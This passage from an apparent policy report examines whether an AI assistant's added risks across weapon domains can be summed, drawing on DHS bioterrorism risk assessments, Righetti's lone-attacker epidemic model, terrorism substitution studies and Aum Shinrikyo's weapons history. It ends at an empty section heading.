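The company with four teams has no equivalent of that merger. As long as the selection probabilities add up to 1, a terrorist who could use any of the 28 agents counts as one attacker, not 28. DHS and the reviewers later disagreed about whether the probabilities did add up to 1. In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said the reviewers had accused it of sampling the branches separately, so that their probabilities need not sum to 1. DHS answered that it had split each choice with several branches into a series of two-way choices, and that this guaranteed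 the correct sum.

Even with the sum correct, readers could learn little about the total from the assessment. DHS divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so the average risks summed to 1. If every agent became twice as dangerous, the published ranking would not change. The National Research Council complained that it could not recover the actual expected deaths because the report did not give the divisor. DHS replied that officials had asked for relative risks and that it could remove the division at the "push of a button". Relative risks may be enough to decide which vaccine to buy first, but they can't show how much a new technology adds to the total.

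### The objection that attackers adapt

The review's main objection was that the tree treated a terrorist's choice of weapon as a random event, like the failure of a valve. Terrorists observe defences, look for weaknesses and change their plans. For decisions this complex, the National Research Council argued, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee said the assessment also contained mathematical errors and was needlessly complex, and recommended that nobody base decisions on it until DHS had corrected its faults.

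Five members of the committee repeated the case for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagine experts using the same method before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and aeroplanes as its weapon. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a small figure, so the danger would have looked insignificant.

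This analogy is less convincing than the objection it illustrates. Any scenario described in enough detail has a small probability, and an event tree is meant to add up many of them. But the probabilities that attackers will choose each option no longer apply once the options change, and nothing in the tree revises them. This happens, for example, if airlines lock their cockpit doors or an assistant makes a certain pathogen easier to produce.

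DHS denied that it had ignored terrorists' ability to think. Analysts from the intelligence agencies had supplied the probabilities after discussing what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. DHS noted that Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had defended this approach at a meeting in 2007. It also cited a poll of specialists by the risk analysts Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell as evidence that the field was divided. A simpler analysis that DHS ran alongside the event tree confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities.

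DHS is right that an expert's probability estimate can take an attacker's aims into account, but the expert is judging only the options available at the time of the interview. To learn what a general assistant would change, officials would have to interview the experts again for each combination of domains. They would need to do this even if two rankings of the existing threats agreed.

### The attacker's decision tree

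The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offers several alternatives. One, the Bioterrorist Decision Model, keeps much of the 2006 tree but represents the attack from the terrorist's side. Wherever the terrorist makes a decision, the computer picks the branch with the greatest expected damage. Chance events and US government actions remain uncertain, with a single probability for each outcome. The model also simplifies the elaborate casualty estimates and drops the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks.

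Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, continued this work with two co-authors. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) draws the same contrast between natural or engineering hazards and adversaries who can observe weaknesses and adapt to them.

An example shows why the choice of weapon matters when adding risks. A group is certain to carry out one attack, using explosives, chemicals or a pathogen. Without the assistant, and allowing for the chance of failure, the attack would kill an average of 80 people with explosives, 30 with chemicals or 20 with a pathogen. The assistant raises the average to 120 for chemicals and 100 for the pathogen but doesn't change it for explosives. These numbers are also invented.

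Suppose the group's probabilities are fixed, as in the 2006 tree, at one-half for explosives and one-quarter for each of the other options. An attacker who maximises damage, as in the decision tree, always chooses the deadliest option. The rule of weights falls between these two cases if each option's weight is its expected number of deaths.

| How the group chooses | Expected deaths without the assistant | Added by help with biology alone | Added by help with chemistry alone | Sum of the two | Added by help with both |
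|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 52.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Probabilities in proportion to expected deaths | 59.2 | 23.2 | 37.1 | 60.3 | 43.4 |
| Always the deadliest option | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If the group chooses each weapon with a fixed probability, the risks are exactly additive, because help with chemistry cannot draw anyone away from biology. If the group always takes the deadliest option, the joint increase is the larger of the two stand-alone increases, and help with biology adds nothing once the assistant also helps with chemistry. If four domains gave equal increases, the joint increase would be a quarter of their sum.

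The disagreement between DHS and its reviewers was therefore also, in effect, about whether risks add across domains. An analyst who treats attackers' choices as fixed assumes that they do, while one who models attackers as seeking only to maximise harm assumes that only the most dangerous domain counts.

DHS considered it unrealistic to model attackers as maximising deaths. A biological attack involves many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict the consequences. Terrorists would act on their own expectations, which might be quite wrong, and nobody had good data on them. Their aims were also too complicated to reduce to a number of deaths.

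The National Research Council partly anticipated this in its review. In another of its proposals, the government invests in defences and the attacker then picks the most damaging response. The Council describes this model as very conservative. If attackers want something other than deaths, the defender does better than the model calculates. According to an appendix to the review, the model is meant to recommend prudent investments, not to describe what terrorists do.

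That defence works for a government deciding how to protect a country, but less well for a company estimating how much risk its product adds. The maximising group in the table causes the most deaths both before and after the assistant's release, but its increase of 40 is the smallest of the three. An attacker who was already using the best available method has less to gain from help. Assuming the worst case about attackers' choices can therefore lead to an underestimate of uplift.

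A capable assistant might also weaken DHS's argument over time. Attackers misjudge their options because they lack expertise, and an assistant that answered their questions could correct some of those mistakes. Attackers would then behave more like the maximisers in the decision tree, so the separate increases in risk would become less additive, although the attacks could be worse.

Later work has looked for an approach between the two extremes. Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016), in *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, assume that the defender makes the best available decision, but not that the attacker does. They represent the defender's limited knowledge of the attacker's motives and abilities as probabilities that depend on the circumstances. This keeps the experts' uncertainty without holding the attacker's choice fixed. It comes closest to what the company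 needs, although the company would still have to estimate the probabilities.

None of this determines how many attacks there will be. The National Research Council called the frequency stage of the 2006 tree "a distracting embellishment" and wanted DHS to remove it. It also thought there was little point in calculating the risk of a second attack, because a first would change every assumption in the assessment. Leaving out frequency is reasonable for ranking pathogens, but the company needs to know whether the assistant creates new attackers, and a tree that starts with a determined attacker cannot show that. It assumes that the pool is actor-limited. An analyst could fix this by giving the attacker the option of doing nothing, but would then need to know how attractive that option is.

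### From pathogens to every unconventional weapon

The 2006 assessment covered attackers' choice between pathogens. A general assistant raises the wider question of how they choose between a pathogen, a chemical and a bomb. A 2007 presidential directive had already called for a single assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the National Research Council advised against extending the existing method to chemical and radioactive weapons.

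The National Research Council's own alternative, a decision tree, would not necessarily have solved the problem. In a table comparing the methods, the Council suggests that analysts could use a different tree for each type of threat and compare the results afterwards. A terrorist in the biological tree could then switch between pathogens but not to chemicals. A group that can afford only one programme would appear in every tree, so adding the trees' results together would count it more than once. To avoid this, a single tree would have to include the choice among all the weapons.

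DHS later built the Integrated Terrorism Risk Assessment. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a government comparison of the dangers facing the United States, says the 2011 edition had three components, one for biological weapons, one for chemical weapons, and one for radiological and nuclear weapons. All three used probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes the disputed event tree. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* used the terrorism assessment's estimates for five kinds of attack: nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical, and the contamination of food with a chemical or biological agent.

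The probabilities and casualty estimates are secret. The public overview of these attacks refers readers to classified technical reports for details of the method, and does not explain how the terrorists choose between kinds of weapon. It recommends the 2008 review as the most comprehensive and critical account of the approach, though somewhat dated. The word "integrated" therefore tells us that the assessment put the weapons in one framework, but not whether an easier biological attack would make a chemical one less likely.

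This gap may not matter when comparing present dangers, because expected deaths add up as long as all five estimates describe the same world. It would matter if someone used the integrated assessment to predict the effect of a new assistant by raising one probability and leaving the others unchanged, which would bring back the additive assumption of the 2006 tree. The assessment also would not count an attacker who gave up on all these weapons and built an ordinary bomb.

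The estimates also don't give the number of people behind the attacks. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* counts only successful attacks, excluding plots that the authorities stop and devices that fail. One success a century could come from a single competent group or from a hundred incompetent ones, and an assistant that supplied the missing competence would have very different effects in the two cases.

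## How many would-be attackers there are, and whether domains share them

To use the choice model, the board would need to know how many people want to cause mass harm and how many of them appear on more than one team's list. Nobody has counted them directly. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives the most detailed public estimate, but only for epidemics that a lone attacker starts on purpose.

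### A model of lone attackers

AI companies test how much their models help people with biology, and Righetti wanted to convert the results of such tests into estimates of risk. "Lone" attackers here are individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic is an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six quantities:

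expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people who could afford the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered, and O is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as having to obtain materials without alerting the police. R, the rate of intent, is the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year. E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and D is the number of people the epidemic would kill.

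Righetti divides people into three groups by education and compares the present with a scenario in which AI is a good coach. In that scenario, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and it helps them write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Where the table gives two figures, the second is for the scenario.

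| | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past the obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Of the 150,000 biologists, 20 per cent could make the virus today and 65 per cent of those would get past the obstacles, which leaves 19,500. At a rate of 0.3 attackers per million people a year, that group would include 0.006 attackers a year. The other two groups add about 0.002, for a total of roughly one capable attacker every 125 years. A release has a 20 per cent chance of starting an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic is about 0.16 per cent.

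Righetti's published figures come from simulations that draw each quantity from a range, and closely match the result of this simple multiplication. Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90 per cent ranges.

| | Without the AI coach | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
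| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' medians | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti estimates that if AI also helped people identify a more dangerous virus, the chance would rise to 1.3 per cent and expected deaths to 52,000.

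The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's numbers before giving their own, so their agreement supports those numbers less than independent estimates would. The reviewers also disagreed with each other so much that some of their ranges did not overlap. The death estimates are medians of the simulations, and an average would be higher because a few simulations produce enormous epidemics.

### How rare the intent is

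The rate of intent matters most for the board's question and is among the least certain numbers. Righetti estimates it in several ways. A database of unconventional weapons lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins, and about half of those people seem to have had a science degree. Spread over 21 million graduates and 30 years, that is one attempt per 100 million graduates a year, or 0.01 per million. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the organisations that had pursued unconventional weapons since 1970 and judged which would have wanted a contagious pathogen if they could have got one. She counted about 2.5 cases, which gives a rate four or five times lower. The only strong case on her list is Aum Shinrikyo, which had far too many members to count as a lone attacker.

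The rate of other kinds of violence gives an upper limit for the rate of deliberate epidemics. The United States had 158 public mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, or one a year for every 66 million adults, and Righetti thinks deliberate epidemics are at least ten times rarer. Another estimate starts with the 0.2 per cent of American adults who might hold views, such as hatred of humanity, whose extreme versions could justify an epidemic, and then estimates how many would act on them. The median result is one attempt every ten years among 210 million adults. This is a very rough guide, because the group sizes come partly from the membership of online forums, where many people are not serious.

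One of the comparisons appears to contain an error. The main text puts known plots to assassinate American presidents since the Second World War at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix divides the same 32 plots by all the adults alive over the whole period and gets one per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, which is the correct figure. Righetti's final rate for graduates, 0.03 per million, is close to the geometric mean of 0.1 and the database's 0.01. Righetti didn't use a formula to get this rate, but the geometric mean with the corrected figure would be about 0.005. The appendix ends with an even lower rate of one person in a billion per year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion, which is 30 times below the rate in the main model.

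Public records may also undercount would-be attackers. Police forces do not have to report every plot they stop, and people who give up early may never be noticed. Public records show about one American case involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year seriously intend to use it. If interest in pathogens is as badly undercounted, the higher rate could be about right.

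A survey by Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, also from 2025, points to a much higher rate. They asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters what proportion of people with biology doctorates, and what proportion of non-experts, would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create a biological weapon that could cause an epidemic, with the aim of killing more than 10,000 people. As Righetti reports the results, the typical answer was about one in 100,000 for those with doctorates and one in 10 million for non-experts. Those rates imply 3.5 people a year among the 150,000 biologists and 20 million graduates, more than five times Righetti's estimate. Righetti treats the survey as an upper limit. Two respondents gave answers equal to one person in a thousand, which suggests that some misread the question.

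The two sources are closer on laboratory skill. The survey implies that about 11 per cent of the biologists and 1 per cent of the graduates could make the virus, while Righetti's figures are 20 and 1 per cent. Individual survey answers, however, differed by several orders of magnitude. Righetti also found that the survey's answers roughly matched the model's results for the most severe scenario, but the survey is not an independent check because it was one of the model's inputs.

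### From capable attackers to would-be attackers

The model's headline figures count only people who could succeed. The board also needs to know how many would try, since the same assistant might help them do something else. Applying the rates of intent to everyone in the three groups gives a rough answer, although Righetti does not make this calculation:

0.045 biologists + 0.6 graduates + 2 others = about 2.6 people a year

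In the scenario with the AI coach, the rates for graduates and others double, and the total rises to about 5.2.

This applies R more broadly than its definition allows. Righetti uses R for people who could make a virus and get past the obstacles, and someone with no hope of success may never begin. But several of the estimates behind R divide known cases by the whole population of graduates or adults, so they are rates for everyone in those groups, capable or not. The uncertainty about R matters more than this mismatch. At the appendix's rate of one in a billion, the total is 0.2 people a year, or one person every four or five years.

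Whichever rate is right, almost all of these people lack the capability to cause an epidemic, even after the AI coach raises the risk sevenfold. Today, about 1 in 330 would-be attackers is capable (0.008 of 2.6 a year). With the AI coach, about 1 in 90 is capable (0.056 of 5.2 a year).

People with doctorates in biology make up about three-quarters of the capable attackers today, but only about an eighth of those the AI coach adds. A physics graduate who needs a chatbot to learn virology could as easily ask it about chemistry or explosives, whereas a virologist may think only of viruses. The added risk in biology therefore comes mostly from people the other teams are most likely to have counted too.

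### Intent that rises with feasibility

In the scenario, the rate of intent doubles for everyone except the biologists. Righetti explains in a footnote that more people might be willing to try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. Someone who expects a year's work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months' work and a 20 per cent chance.

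The assumption that AI doubles intent accounts for nearly half of the added risk. If AI improved people's skills but left their intent unchanged, multiplying the central values would give an annual risk of about 0.7 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent when intent doubles. The effect is stronger in simulations that change the assumptions only for graduates. If 10 per cent of them could make a virus, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If instead one in a million wanted to, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

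It is now harder to assume a fixed pool of attackers. The doubling adds about 2.6 people a year who would try to make a virus. They may be people who had never seriously considered mass harm until it looked easy, in which case the pool has grown. Or they may have wanted to kill many people all along and dropped a plan for a bombing, in which case the pool is the same size. Righetti's R combines the number of people who want mass harm with the share of them who would choose a virus, and a model with only one weapon cannot separate the two.

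Once the company has several such models, the board would count some attackers more than once if the extra attackers in each were the same people changing their plans. Adding them might be correct if they were new and each weapon attracted different people.

There is little evidence on which explanation is better. The number of people who want to attack does change for reasons unrelated to feasibility. For example, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. But publicity for a weapon does not always attract attackers. According to research that Righetti cites, the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

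### How long attackers persevere

Many people who start on a difficult attack would soon give up. Righetti estimates that half of those who put in a month's work would stop before the end of the second month, half of the rest before the end of the fourth, and so on. The share still working after t months is therefore about 1/t. The estimate draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey and on Hadshar's reading of past plots. As a check, Righetti looked at how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses.

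| Still working after | Righetti's estimate | Survey | 13 plots with unconventional weapons | 14 lone-attacker plots, mostly with explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% | 35–50% | 46% | 67% |
| 6 months | 16% | 15–25% | 38% | 33% |
| 12 months | 8% | 5–8% | 23% | 7% |
| 24 months | 4% | about 1% | 8% | 7% |

The figures for how long past plotters kept going are minimums, since many stopped only because the police arrested them. Plotters with unconventional weapons seem to have been more likely to keep going for a year than those with explosives, but the difference is between three people and one. Databases also tend to miss people who give up after a few weeks, which would make attackers look more persistent than they are.

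An AI coach that saves time is especially useful to impatient would-be attackers. Righetti gives the example of ten people, eight of whom would work for one month and two for three months. If one month's work brings a 10 per cent chance of success and three months' work a 50 per cent chance, the expected number of successes is 1.8 (8 × 10% + 2 × 50%). If AI let everyone do three months' work in one, the expected number would be 5 (10 × 50%).

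The same impatience means that a little help from an assistant would make almost no difference. According to the survey, a graduate has a 0.8 per cent chance of making the virus after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after a year. The few who would last a year or more account for 63 per cent of the expected successes. An assistant would have to get novices through the work in three to six months to make much difference.

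People who give up on making a virus may still pursue mass harm by other means. Righetti suggests that many potential attackers are unwilling to spend long on biological weapons because easier methods, such as conventional explosives, are available. The same person could therefore be counted in the biology team's figures in March and the engineering team's in May. The curve describes only how long people work on a plot, so they may remain dangerous for longer than it shows.

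### Who is misusing AI models now

Righetti's attackers are hypothetical, but AI companies can observe some real ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the copying of Anthropic's models by rival laboratories. Chemical weapons are not among them, although the biology cases include work on toxins.

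The people behind the cyber operations wanted secrets, money or political influence. A Russian espionage group broke into Ukrainian and European organisations and stole the designs of a drone's vision system. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates looked for flaws in security software and targeted about fifty organisations. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters collective stole customer data and demanded payment to keep it private. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, stole data about political parties' supporters and published it so that anyone could look people up by name. One set of criminals claimed it could control the current in customers' home electric-car chargers, which might have hurt someone, but its aim was to extort money. None of these operations was reported as an attempt to kill large numbers of people.

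The five biology cases involve people Anthropic calls "working scientists", and it does not assert that they intended harm. In one, virologists with a state grant planned to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. In another, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The other three concerned the genes that poxviruses use to evade immunity, animal venoms, and the redesign of toxins for a national programme. The work in all five has possible medical uses. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity from institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

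A count of people who want mass death would miss the danger from state weapons programmes, in which the people in charge have the intent and the scientists who supply the skill may not want to harm anyone. Anthropic says that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

Six cases involved conventional weapons. Three came from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. The Yemeni group worked on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres and on guidance software for a rocket, which it test-fired, apparently without success. A team of Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets without a person's approval. Others worked on torpedo defence, software for jamming radar, the purchase of restricted goods, and intelligence about foreign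 microwave weapons. These people wanted to fight wars or supply those who do. The four groups building weapons already had expertise and access to hardware, unlike the novices who account for most of the added risk in Righetti's model.

At least one actor worked in more than one domain. An account linked to Iran compiled handbooks for targeting American naval forces and researched security flaws in shipboard systems, which combines conventional warfare with hacking. The same account helped build a system for mass surveillance inside Iran. The Russian spies who stole drone designs also worked across two domains, since they used hacking to obtain military technology. No one in the biology cases appears elsewhere in the report. But Anthropic withheld those researchers' countries and institutions, so an outsider can't tell whether the states that employ them are also behind some of the hacking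 or weapons projects.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), biosecurity specialist David Stiefel concludes that the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI. That is true of hacking, fraud and weapons for war, but the evidence is much weaker for catastrophic biology, because nobody has shown that the scientists in these cases meant to hurt anyone.

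### What the reported cases leave out

The report does not settle whether the domains have separate pools of attackers, even though the spies, extortionists, virologists and missile engineers it describes have little in common. It covers only detected users of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. People who used another company's model, or ran one on their own computers, would not appear. Anthropic thinks it is the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse for biological weapons, so there are no similar reports from OpenAI or Google to compare. Righetti expects government agencies with secret intelligence to be better placed than outside researchers to estimate the rate of intent.

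Published cases probably overrepresent organised groups. These groups send thousands of messages over weeks or months and reuse accounts and servers, which gives investigators a trail. A disturbed loner might ask a few crude questions, receive a refusal and leave. Anthropic notes that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, and such a user is less likely to produce a case novel enough to publish.

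The report identifies nobody who wanted to start an epidemic, but this is almost no evidence that such people do not exist, because even perfect detection might have found none. Suppose that 2.6 people a year would try to start one, that a third of them use Anthropic's models (an invented share), and that the company detects and reports them all. Over the nine months that the report covers, the expected number found would be 0.65, and the chance of finding none would be 52 per cent. At the lower rate in Righetti's appendix, that chance would be about 95 per cent.

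### Separate pools or a shared one

The strongest evidence for separate pools is that motives limit the choice of weapon. Most terrorists want attention or political change more than they want to kill as many people as possible. Even groups that want mass casualties may reject a contagious disease because it would spread to their own side. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. Training also affects the choice of weapon. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspects of sending the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, was an anthrax researcher. Partly for this reason, Righetti gives biologists a rate of intent ten times that of other graduates.

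Risks from the same attacker in different domains can also be added if the attacker can do several things at once. The Iranian account was used for naval targeting and domestic surveillance at the same time, and a state with enough staff can run a missile programme and a hacking unit without taking people from either. If an assistant speeds up both, the company should count both increases in risk. Adding them double counts when one project replaces another, as it usually would for a lone attacker with a few months and a small budget.

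The case for a shared pool rests on those loners. Righetti looked for past criminals who resembled someone who would start an epidemic, and found four who came closest. Ted Kaczynski mailed bombs to bring down industrial society, and Eric Harris, who wrote of his hatred of humanity, attacked his school with guns and explosives. The other two were Ivins and Seiichi Endo, who tried to produce biological agents for Aum Shinrikyo. Kaczynski and Harris never used a biological weapon, although this estimate of biological risk is based partly on them, and an engineering team making the same kind of list for explosives would include them both.

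Some of this overlap comes from the method. There have been almost no deliberate epidemics, so an analyst has to guess which bombers and poisoners would have used a contagious virus if they could. That guess is reasonable for attackers who want to kill as many people as possible and have no attachment to a particular weapon. Righetti also points out that lone attackers have fewer allies to protect, which removes one reason organised groups avoid contagious diseases.

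Probably most people who would start an epidemic would also set off a bomb, but very few bombers would start an epidemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineering team lists 100 would-be attackers a year and the biology team lists 3, all of whom are also on the engineering list. Adding the lists gives 103 people instead of 100, an error the board could ignore. But if help with explosives led one of the three to build a bomb instead of a virus, the expected deaths from epidemics would fall by about a third, and epidemics may account for nearly all the deaths that the company is worried about. The board therefore needs to know how many of the few people who would start an epidemic would settle for something else, and the share of bombers who would consider a virus is of little help in working that out.

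## What happens when one method of attack becomes harder or easier

Nobody has measured how many of the people who would start an epidemic would use a bomb if they couldn't. But governments have taken away methods that terrorists relied on in several cases, and economists and criminologists have studied what the terrorists did next. The best-studied case is airline hijacking.

### Metal detectors at airports

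Few air passengers in the United States had to pass through a metal detector before 1973. In the five years before airports there began to screen every passenger on 5 January 1973, hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights, according to Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker*. Airports in other countries soon did the same. According to the economist William Landes's *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, the authorities caught 15 per cent of American hijackers within a year in 1968. From 1973 to 1976 they caught all of them, and hijackings became much rarer.

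Landes studied only hijackings, so he could not tell whether would-be hijackers had given up or turned to other kinds of attack. To find out, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, counted several types of international terrorist attack in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. They added variables that switch on when a new policy begins. If kidnappings then exceed the number the model would otherwise predict, they attribute the excess to the policy.

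Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, gives the estimates for metal detectors:

| Type of attack | Change per quarter |
|---|---|
| Hijackings | 14 fewer |
| Other hostage-taking, such as kidnappings | almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

Hijackings had averaged just over 16 a quarter worldwide before the detectors nearly ended them. But other hostage-takings increased almost as much as hijackings fell. Enders describes this as one-for-one substitution into other attacks that take a lot of organising, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Sandler thinks the new attacks did society more harm than the hijackings would have.

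After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but terrorists killed more diplomats and soldiers outside their protected compounds.

The figures for metal detectors don't quite fit "one-for-one". The two increases add up to 19 attacks a quarter, five more than the drop in hijackings. One hijacking may take as much money and planning as several assassinations, which would explain the difference. Or some of the increase may have been unrelated to airport security. Hijackers also had various motives, and someone who seized a plane for ransom would probably not have turned to assassination instead. Enders and Sandler found that the detectors also reduced attacks on diplomats, so not every other kind of attack became more common.

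The US State Department totals that Sandler uses suggest that terrorism as a whole did not decline. International attacks averaged 377 a year from 1970 to 1972 and 395 a year from 1973 to 1976. This is what we would expect if terrorists had switched methods, but the evidence is weak because the annual count had just jumped from 264 to 558 for other reasons.

Hsu and Apel's *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (2015) covered only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. These groups had lost a method, so a one-for-one switch to other methods should have been easiest to see among them. The results were mixed. Some of the groups' other types of attack, targets and weapons became more common, which criminologists call displacement. Others became less common even though the detectors did nothing to prevent them, which is called a diffusion of benefits.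 Hsu's dissertation, *Unstoppable?* (2011), had examined three counterterrorism measures and found that most of the effects came without displacement.

Sandler also expected tighter security in the United States to push terrorists towards attacking Americans abroad. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested this with the security measures that followed September 11, 2001, and did not find the expected increase in attacks on American targets overseas. Their study concerns places rather than weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about a choice between a pathogen and a bomb. Still, one-for-one substitution now looks like the upper end of what happens when a method becomes harder, not the normal result.

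### Ordinary crime

Criminologists have far more cases to work with. Critics of locks, street lighting and extra patrols have argued for decades that such measures only move crime around. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, collected the evaluations that had tested for this. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they started with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 tested for displacement or diffusion. Those 102 contained 574 separate tests, and two reviewers judged each one independently.

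They found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of the tests and signs of diffusion in 27 per cent. The first figure is the share of tests in which any displacement appeared, however small, not the share of prevented crimes that happened anyway in another form. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, when displacement does occur, it tends to be smaller than the reduction in the original crime. On average, well under a quarter of prevented crimes may have been displaced, although these figures would miss displacement to a place or a type of crime that nobody checked.

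Reviews of policing have reached similar conclusions. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) examined police operations that concentrated on particular places and found that, in most cases, crime also fell in the surrounding streets. They concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that nearby areas are more likely to benefit. Another review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, found 43 studies of areas larger than a crime hot spot, so researchers know less about offenders who move further away.

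Displacement is usually partial because the alternative is usually worse for the offender. A burglar who preferred the house across the road would have robbed it instead. Many crimes also begin with a particular opportunity, such as an unlocked car, and someone who finds the car locked may walk home. Diffusion probably occurs because offenders don't know exactly where a new measure applies. An AI company could benefit from the same uncertainty. A user who is refused help with a pathogen might assume that the company is watching the account and decide not to ask about explosives.

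But car thieves are a poor guide to people who want to kill thousands. A thief who gives up loses little, while someone who believes humanity deserves to die still wants to kill after one method becomes harder. The terrorists in Enders and Sandler's data are more like the second person, and they switched methods more than ordinary criminals do. However, most of them wanted publicity or concessions, which a kidnapping can achieve about as well as a hijacking. It is harder to find a substitute for a weapon that can kill millions.

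### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several weapons in the hope of killing on that scale. Most of the detailed knowledge of its programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which included interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* how the cult moved between weapons.

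The biological programme began in earnest in 1990, after the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered his followers to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. They sprayed what they had made from trucks near airports, naval bases and government buildings, but nobody fell ill. That autumn the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled both its biological and chemical facilities.

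In 1992 the cult started again, this time with anthrax. Members also travelled to Congo that October to look for the Ebola virus, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The anthrax attacks of 1993 failed, and so did a second attempt with botulinum toxin. Meanwhile the cult's chemists had made sarin, a nerve agent, and in November 1993 the cult began work on a sarin plant. It released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

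Bleek writes that Aum pursued chemical weapons in parallel with biological ones and "ultimately as a substitute" for them. Both points matter when adding up risks. Aum could run both programmes for several years, so experts in biology and chemistry would each have been right to count it as a threat. When the biological programme kept failing, the cult relied on the chemical one. The programmes also shared some staff. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was one of the two men who made sarin in 1993.

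Chemistry suited the cult better than biology because it demanded less hands-on experience. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes laboratory skill that people acquire only through practice. Danzig made this comparison when he presented the research in Washington, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). After the cult's failures with biological weapons, Asahara concluded that American officials had exaggerated the danger of these weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

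If Aum's biological attacks had worked, the cult might never have attacked the subway. It would then have made a similar number of attacks, but possibly killed many more people. Aum is a single, very strange case. It had thousands of members, a leader whose enthusiasms changed from year to year, and scientists who also looked into plasma guns and earthquake machines. Few other groups have had enough money to keep trying after so many failures.

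### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

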